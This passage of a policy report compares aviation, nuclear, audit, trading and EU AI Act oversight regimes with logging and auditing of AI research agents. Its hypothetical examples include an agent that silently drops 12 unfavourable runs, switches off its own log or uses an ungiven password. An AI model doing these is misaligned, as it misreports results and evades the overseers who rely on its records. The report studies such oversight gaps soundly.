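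*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) gives some reason for caution, although it did not test ASRS itself. It covered 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after accidents, their own and other companies', and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near-misses without clear signs of danger, and an agent quietly dropping 12 measurements is an incident of this kind.

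Voluntary reports also cannot measure how often something happens. Suppose mechanics make an error 1,000 times one year and report 10% of the cases, which gives 100 reports. The next year they make it 750 times but report 20%, which gives 150. Reports have risen by half even though errors have fallen by a quarter. The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS data for trends and recommends it for finding hazards that deserve further study. NASA also does not verify the reports.

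Even when data is good, someone has to look for patterns in it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The magazine Flying reported that data showed more than 15,000 near misses there between helicopters and commercial aircraft from October 2021 to December 2024, or roughly 13 a day. In 85 of these, the aircraft came extremely close. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA had not analysed its data sufficiently or acted in time.

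According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, a news report on the board's findings, the FAA missed the pattern partly because it largely reviewed events one at a time, asking whether anyone had broken a rule. Bhandari's drug company similarly missed its pattern by approving one classification after another. FAA managers had also often discouraged staff from filing reports because they made the facility look bad. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review the data in the official probable cause, a finding that an investigator who worked for the FAA would have found harder to publish.

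### Event notification at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators cannot wait for accidents to learn from, so 10 CFR 50.72 requires the operator of an American power reactor to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about a fixed list of events, most of which harm nobody. The table gives the main ones as of 2025. In May of that year, an executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale.

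| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| One hour | The operator declares an emergency, or deliberately departs from its licence conditions to protect the public |
| Four hours | The reactor's protection system shuts it down unexpectedly; the licence conditions force a shutdown; the operator plans a press release about a safety matter |
| Eight hours | A main safety barrier has seriously degraded; a fault could have stopped a safety system from working; an ambulance takes a contaminated person to hospital |

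The NRC publishes most of these notifications within days. Operators must also report many of the events in writing within 60 days, giving the causes and planned corrections.

Operators need little judgement about harm to apply the list. They must report an unexpected shutdown even if everything worked as it should and the reactor was running again by evening. A rule for research agents could likewise name events that software can detect, such as an agent switching off its own log or using a password nobody gave it. The company would then have to report the event before deciding whether it mattered.

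### Resident inspectors

The NRC also keeps its own inspectors at the plants. It authorised the resident inspector programme in 1977, two years before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. After the accident, the NRC expanded the programme to place at least two inspectors at each plant. They walk through the buildings, watch tests, attend meetings and read the staff's reports of problems.

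Under 10 CFR 50.70, a nuclear plant's operator must give resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally stay at one site for no more than seven years, to keep them from growing too close to the people there. Proposals to station auditors inside AI companies are similar, but resident inspectors are there by law and work for the government.

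NRC inspections have caught serious faults before they did damage. In 2010 the commission found that the plans for a severe flood at Fort Calhoun, a plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska, relied partly on sandbags and were inadequate. The operator disputed the finding but improved its defences. In June 2011 the river surrounded the plant, which had already shut down for refuelling, and the defences protected its essential equipment.

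Davis-Besse, in Ohio, is the best-known failure. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the hot, pressurised water.

The resident inspectors had full access to the site while the hole grew. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. NRC inspectors had known of signs of a leak, such as boric acid deposits and clogged filters, but had not recognised what these meant. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a well-run plant, so it gave the plant less attention. The operator had also supplied false information, which it admitted in 2006 when it agreed to pay $28 million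 to avoid prosecution.

The regulator was also slow to act on its suspicions. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the cost to the company had heavily influenced that decision. The NRC got the evidence through its access to the plant, but it also needed people who understood boric acid and managers willing to close a profitable plant.

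### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also let the company's own staff do part of the checking. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, and federal law allows it to delegate. Under Organization Designation Authorization, selected Boeing employees approve designs and tests on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

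The Transportation Department's inspector general later counted how many certification plans the FAA had delegated to Boeing. Each plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that one part of the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans at first, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

Delegation would have mattered less if the FAA had known what MCAS did. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis described software that could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees, while the version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees each time it activated. In October 2019, an international team of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and that its staff could not assess the system as a whole. The team also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the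 FAA.

The House Transportation Committee reached similar conclusions in September 2020. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that some of these employees knew of problems and did not tell the FAA, and that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected.

Congress amended the scheme that December. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and supervisors who interfere with delegated work can be fined. The law also limits delegation for new and critical design features until the FAA has reviewed them.

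These reforms did not prevent failures at Boeing's factory. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The NTSB found that workers had removed the panel during a repair and that nobody had made the record Boeing's procedure required, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. The NTSB also faulted the FAA's surveillance of Boeing. Investigators could not hear the cockpit conversation because the two-hour recorder had overwritten it.

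### Which duties depend on a visible accident

After a crash, investigators know which recorder to open, and fatal airline crashes are rare enough for the NTSB to spend a year or more on each. Auditors of research agents have neither advantage, because a false finding looks like a true one and a company may have thousands of runs a night to choose from. An investigation board would be useful after an obvious event such as a break-in or a laboratory fire, but it would seldom learn of a case like the comparison of recipes A and B.

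The time limits on flight recordings also work only if someone notices a problem quickly. Twenty-five hours of cockpit audio is enough if an airline hears of a near collision the next morning. But other laboratories may take a year to discover that they cannot repeat an experiment, so an agent's log must be kept for years, as the records of a drug safety study are.

ASRS does not need a crash, but it needs a witness who knows that something went wrong and would otherwise keep quiet for fear of punishment. Limited immunity might persuade a scientist to report having approved an agent's work too quickly, but it gives the agent no similar incentive because the agent has no licence to lose. If the agent made its mistake while everyone was asleep, there may be no witness to report it.

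The nuclear duties depend least on an accident happening first, because the notification list includes warning signs and inspectors are on site even when nothing has gone wrong. But the duties were designed for a plant that two people can walk around. OpenAI's agents produce more transcripts than its staff could read, so a resident inspector there would need software to choose a sample. If OpenAI supplied that software, the inspector would be relying on the company under inspection, as regulators did when they delegated certification work to Boeing.

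## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Boeing paid the employees who approved its designs for the FAA. Most commercial audits have the same conflict of interest, because the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Auditors may lose the client if they report a serious problem, and they risk a lawsuit or a damaged reputation for overlooking it only if somebody finds out.

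### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses, although several were not independent enough to be left off its own books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

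Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept the client. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed one of its own accounting specialists, who had objected to some of Enron's methods, from the account.

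The Andersen partner who ran Enron's audit from Houston depended on Enron far more than the firm did. Andersen took in about $9.3 billion worldwide in 2001, and Enron supplied well under 1% of it. Economists had argued that a large audit firm has too much to lose to favour one client, but that argument applies less to a partner who depends heavily on one. A whole firm that audits frontier AI developers could be as dependent on one client as that partner was, since there are only a handful of such developers to work for.

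Andersen also destroyed evidence. In October 2001, after learning that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was asking about Enron, Andersen's staff shredded documents and deleted emails. They stopped when a subpoena arrived in November. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the trial judge had not required proof that Andersen knew it was doing wrong, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

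### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Its main rules for auditors of public companies each answer something that went wrong at Enron.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Other services | An auditor may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, financial computer systems, internal auditing or several other services. The client's audit committee must approve any other work, such as tax advice, in advance |
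| Hiring | A committee of independent directors, not the managers, appoints, pays and oversees the auditor |
| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over after five years |
| Working papers | The auditor must keep them for seven years. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison |
| Inspection | A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them |

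The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress did not adopt the idea. Rotating partners is a weaker remedy because the new partner works for the same audit firm, which earns the same fee. The PCAOB does not have this problem because public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory charge, and the SEC approves its budget.

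The rule on working papers lets an inspector check the auditor separately from the client. An auditor of research agents would have to record which transcripts it read, how it chose them and which oddities it decided to ignore. Without this record, nobody could distinguish a thorough audit that found nothing from a cursory one.

### What the PCAOB's figures measure

PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's finished audits and read the working papers. They record a "Part I.A" deficiency when the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it has more than 100 public-company clients, and at least every three years if it has fewer.

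At the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports much higher 2025 rates at the next two firms, 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB put the rate at 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Audits of brokerage firms did worst, with inspectors faulting 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

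The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, but cautions that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the client's financial statements are materially misstated. The statements may be accurate even if the auditor did too little to check them. Deficiency rates are also a poor estimate of general audit quality, because inspectors select many audits for their apparent risk.

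The recent fall is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that improvement would normally slow down as the rate approached zero, yet it sped up. KPMG's 13% was the worst rate of the four in 2025, but it was better than any of their rates in 2024. Meanwhile, Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, reports that the PCAOB, which carries out the inspections, had its leadership replaced and its budget cut within a year, under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, interprets the same figures as meaningful progress by the firms.

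Either better audits or more lenient inspections would lower the rate. A second team could distinguish between them by reinspecting a sample of the same audits. Four economists used that method to test pollution auditors in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred any firm from auditing a plant for more than three years running and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

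In practice, plants could buy a report. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but measuring a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an auditor about 40,000. Some auditors evidently took no readings. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and hardly read them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the scheme for some plants and not others. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and assigned 233 to the new rules by lot. The other 240 carried on as before. For two years, the new rules worked like this:

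- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants again at a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
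- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some of the ordinary plants, which were audited under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

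| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, which allows the researchers to combine readings for different pollutants. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the cluster of readings just below the particle limit shows that some auditors kept inventing figures.

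The researchers could also rule out that the reform had merely attracted more honest firms. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants where the pool paid them than at plants that paid them directly.

About six months after the last audit visits, engineers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The size of the fall is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on extremely high readings at several plants outside the reform. Capping the top 1% of readings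 cuts the estimate to 0.11. However, those plants had long records of violations, which suggests the readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Readings at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change that year could explain the rise. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A fixed fee would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, as would random assignment if the fee did not cover the work.

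An AI scheme could copy most of this. Developers could pay into a pool, and a public body could assign auditors and send a second team to re-check some of their work. The second team could read the same decision logs as the auditors, whereas the engineers in Gujarat had to measure smoke that had changed since the audit. In the comparison of protein recipes A and B, the team could look up the 12 dropped runs and repeat 40 of the 200 runs at the bench. Random assignment would be harder, because few firms have the skills and each new one would have to learn the developer's secrets. The scheme would also need a regulator that acts on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants.

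### Trading logs

Financial regulators already require companies to log decisions that machines make without human approval. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides features of an order, such as its timing or price, with limited or no human intervention. That is close to the definition of an AI agent.

The EU rules that took effect in January 2018 require high-frequency traders to keep time-sequenced records of every order they place, including those they cancel, for five years. A firm's report of each trade must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. The firm must also record each material change to its trading software, including when it was made, what changed, who made it and who approved it. The original clock standard required high-frequency traders' clocks to stay within 100 microseconds of universal time, compared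 with one second for trades negotiated by voice.

Those identification rules would let a laboratory distinguish an agent's decisions from those of the scientist whose login it used, but they would not show why the agent made a particular choice. Trading regulators infer motives from the order of events, for example when an algorithm repeatedly places large orders and cancels them just after the price moves.

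The United States built a single database for such records, the Consolidated Audit Trail. In May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build the database in 2012, approved their plan in 2016 and was told in July 2024 that it was complete.

According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), exchanges and brokers report the origin of each order and every later routing, change, cancellation and execution. The consolidated audit trail links these events so an investigator can follow one order through several companies. The older system covers only completed trades, so it is of little use against traders who place orders they intend to cancel.

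The SEC estimated in 2016 that this recording system would cost $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The main reason was growth in trading. The plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, and 154 trillion events arrived in 2024. These figures work out to an expected cost of about $3.80 per million records and an actual cost of roughly $1.60, so the total rose even though each record cost less than planned. After cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million. An AI developer would face a similar problem if a law required a full log of every agent's steps and the number of agents then multiplied.

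Brokers sued over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding scheme because it let the exchanges pass all their costs to brokers while keeping control of the budget, and because the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis (Katten, *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*). In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary scheme that splits the cost of each trade evenly between the exchange and the brokers for the buyer and the seller. The American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged that scheme too within days.

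Critics also objected to a government database of what millions of people buy and sell. The original plan would have collected investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The SEC dropped these in stages from 2020, and in January 2026 it let the exchanges delete the personal details they already held. Investigators can still use a code to follow one customer across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker separately for the name. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the Association's president nevertheless called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to order the system. Agents' transcripts could contain patients' records or unpublished results, and a similar code would let an auditor trace a case without seeing whose it was.

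On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the database itself, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data. They would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and retain records of their clock checks for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Public funding would end the dispute between exchanges and brokers, but Congress would then decide the system's budget.

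### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was among the first laws to require audits of algorithms. It covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

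The test compares groups by sex and by race. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software passes 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13. These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. The city's rules apply only if the software carries more weight than any other factor or can override a human decision. An employer can therefore conclude that its recruiters make the decisions and that it needs no audit. A laboratory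 could make the same argument about an agent whose work a scientist approves each morning without reading the log.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit. By early November 2024 they had found 116, from 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to handle job applications, according to an industry report. The city kept no public register. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, so the old results disappeared.

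Most of the audits reported ratios that would not raise suspicion, but many lacked data on applicants' sex or race. Suppose that, in the example above, another 20 people applied without giving their sex and the software rejected them all. If they were all women, the women's rate was really 40 out of 120, and the ratio was 0.67 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Some auditors also used test data instead of records of real applicants. The published results may also be unusually good because an employer that expects a bad one can avoid publishing it by no longer using the software or by deciding that the law does not apply.

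New York City hardly enforced its law on AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had brought no cases by September 2024, although some employers had stopped using the tools. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by a technology company, reports that the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. The city had relied on complaints to find violations but received only two in two years. Rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved, much less that an audit is missing.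 The city has promised improvements.

### Audits and researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has much heavier penalties. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act's strictest duties fall on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content, and take measures against those risks.

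Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. It also may not audit the company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it has not. It must also publish the audit report, with confidential parts removed if necessary. These rules resemble Sarbanes-Oxley, but no equivalent of the PCAOB routinely inspects the auditors' working papers.

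The companies published their first audits in late 2024. Several had hired Big Four firms, and Google and Meta both chose EY. The auditors had to judge whether a platform's measures against risks to society were "reasonable, proportionate and effective". No agreed test exists for this, whereas financial auditors can apply detailed accounting standards. The Commission's audit rules have the platform supply the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who accepted them would be checking the company against its own targets. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where an independent opinion might have been most useful.

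Article 40 gives outside researchers access to platform data without needing a contract with the company. A researcher who wants internal data applies to the national regulator where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland's. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The project must concern the risks the platform poses to society in the EU or its measures against them. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or believes access would endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules for these requests took effect only in October 2025, almost three years after the act entered into force. A separate provision covers data that is already public,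 such as posts and view counts.

The Commission has enforced the provision on public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers use burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act. One of X's three violations was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that banned them from collecting public data automatically. The others were misleading "verified" badges and a defective ad archive. The Commission had opened its cases against all three companies before their first yearly audits came out.

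## The EU's logging rules and their exemption for research, 2021–2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months after it proposed the Digital Services Act. It based the AI Act's structure on EU product safety law, which requires manufacturers to show that a product meets set requirements before selling it. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. For systems it classes as high-risk, it requires automatic logs, access for authorities and reports of serious incidents.

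Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. A few weeks before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. It left two exemptions for research unchanged.

### Which systems are high-risk

Most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but an agent is high-risk only in one of these cases:

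- It is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws.
- Its intended use is on a list in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

Scientific research is not one of the eight areas, so an agent that designs experiments is not high-risk merely because it works unsupervised or handles dangerous materials. Classification depends largely on the provider's intended use. For example, an agent sold for ranking enzymes would become high-risk if its provider sold it for ranking job applicants.

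In 2026 the European Union took machinery, including laboratory robots, out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, including requirements on logs and incident reports, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that acts as a safety component, meaning that it performs a safety function or that its failure would endanger people or property. This would include software that stops a robot arm when someone reaches into its path, but normally not an agent that only chooses the next protein recipe.

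The amended Act lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that outside assessors can apply to cover. The entry helps authorities check that an assessor has the right skills, but it does not make any agent high-risk.

### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

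The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a technical guide, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Providers of other systems must therefore decide which events are relevant, although technical standards may narrow their choice.

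A logged event need not include a reason. If the agent that compared protein recipes A and B were high-risk, its provider could argue that Article 12 requires nothing more than the entry "02:14, mixing time changed from 30 to 60 seconds". An inspector who wanted the agent's stated reason, or the control readings that prompted the change, would have to show that one of the three purposes requires them. It would be even harder to justify requiring a record of the 12 dropped runs, because leaving out a low yield endangers nobody in the laboratory. A provider might therefore decide not to log the omissions at all.

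A bare list of events can leave out why an AI agent acted as it did. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. The agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A log of sales and prices would have shown the losses, but an investigator would have needed the conversations to learn that customers were talking the agent into the discounts.

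### Who keeps the logs and who can see them

Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. When a laboratory rents an agent, the developer may hold the log of the model's answers while the laboratory holds the log of the robot's movements.

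If the six-month minimum applied to the protein experiment of 3 November 2026, the laboratory could delete the log in May 2027. A rival who failed to repeat the result in autumn 2027 might find the log gone. Providers must keep the technical documentation, which covers the system's design and testing, for ten years, so an investigator could find out how the agent was supposed to work long after the record of what it did had been deleted.

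National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can obtain the logs by giving the provider a reasoned request. They can also have full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing. They can get the source code only if they need it to check compliance and have exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient. Companies that break the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

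The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company that made the model. An agent that runs on its developer's own model would usually qualify, but medical devices and other Annex I products stay with national authorities. AI Office inspectors may copy records, question staff and order a company to keep data. The power to question staff matters if Chiodo is right that auditors need access to people more than to documents. However, inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, and several of the leading developers do most of their research in California.

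### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Each type of incident also has a final deadline, counted from when the provider learns of the incident.

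| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Widespread breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or another breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A deployer who discovers a serious incident must tell the provider. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer must report the incident instead, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the law firm Freshfields' account of the Commission's draft guidance. The provider must investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that could compromise a later investigation of the causes.

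The table lists only harms that have already happened, whereas American nuclear operators must also report warning signs. An agent that switched off its own log or used a stolen password would not trigger Article 73 unless one of the listed harms followed.

The 12 dropped runs would not trigger the duty either, because it covers only high-risk systems, and an agent that screens protein recipes is not one. The Act counts indirect harm, so a false result that led to an injury could in principle qualify if it came from a high-risk system.

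### The two exemptions

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no general exemption for research. The Council, which represents national governments, added two such exemptions in its December 2022 version, and the final Act also contains two.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose ...", along with their output. A laboratory that uses a finished agent to study yeast would rely on this exemption. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it is sold or put into service, but does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company that is still debugging the agent would rely on Article 2(8).

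Lawyers disagree about what "scientific" means here. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, contrast scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) draws an analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation. That regulation treats work as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up a production process as product-oriented. On this reading, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific, but getting more computation out of the chips that train commercial models would not.

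Other lawyers have drawn the comparison with EU data protection law, where scientific research is a much broader category that includes technological development and privately funded work. It would therefore cover much of what AI companies do. Pistillo also acknowledges problems with the chemical analogy. The Large Hadron Collider is clearly scientific despite its size, and a general discovery about how models learn may be used in a product a year later.

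The word "sole" probably matters more than "scientific". A company whose agents study deception and also fix faults in a commercial product would fail the test under either definition.

### Four research agents

If a university in the EU builds an agent and uses it only to study yeast, the agent appears to fit Article 2(6), but the university has probably rented the underlying model from a company that trained it for general use. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the exemption still applies, but notes that the article covers "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that a purpose-built system can qualify even if its model does not. That seems the better reading, since few universities train their own large models and the exemption would otherwise help hardly any of them. If the university also used the agent to mark exams, research would no longer be its sole purpose, and marking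 exams is a high-risk use.

A laboratory that buys a commercial general-purpose agent cannot rely on the research exemption in Article 2(6), because the vendor did not develop the agent solely for science. According to the recitals, the Act still covers other AI systems when people use them for research. But an agent used for ordinary experiments is not high-risk, so neither the vendor nor the laboratory has to keep an Article 12 log. The laboratory has few obligations under the Act beyond taking measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

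A laboratory that uses the agent to screen applicants for a research job gives it a high-risk purpose, and so becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the vendor must then supply documents, disclose known weaknesses and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system. If the vendor's terms of use say this, the laboratory could have all the duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

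In the third case, a company tests an insulin pump in which an agent adjusts the dose. The agent will count as high-risk because it is part of the device, its failure could injure a patient, and the pump needs an outside assessment. A trial on patients at home is a real-world test, so Article 2(8) does not exempt it, even though the pump is not yet on sale. The Omnibus extends the Act's scheme for such tests to medical devices, so the company needs an approved plan and must report serious incidents. Medical-device law also has its own rules for clinical studies. Once the pump is on sale, the company must report injuries mainly under device law, and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

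An agent that manages the study but is not part of the pump is probably not high-risk. It might book appointments, collect glucose readings and decide which to exclude as faulty. If it excluded 12 readings that showed dangerously low blood sugar, the pump would look safer than it was, yet the AI Act would not require a log of the decision. The company would have to rely on the rules for clinical research records, which were written with human investigators in mind.

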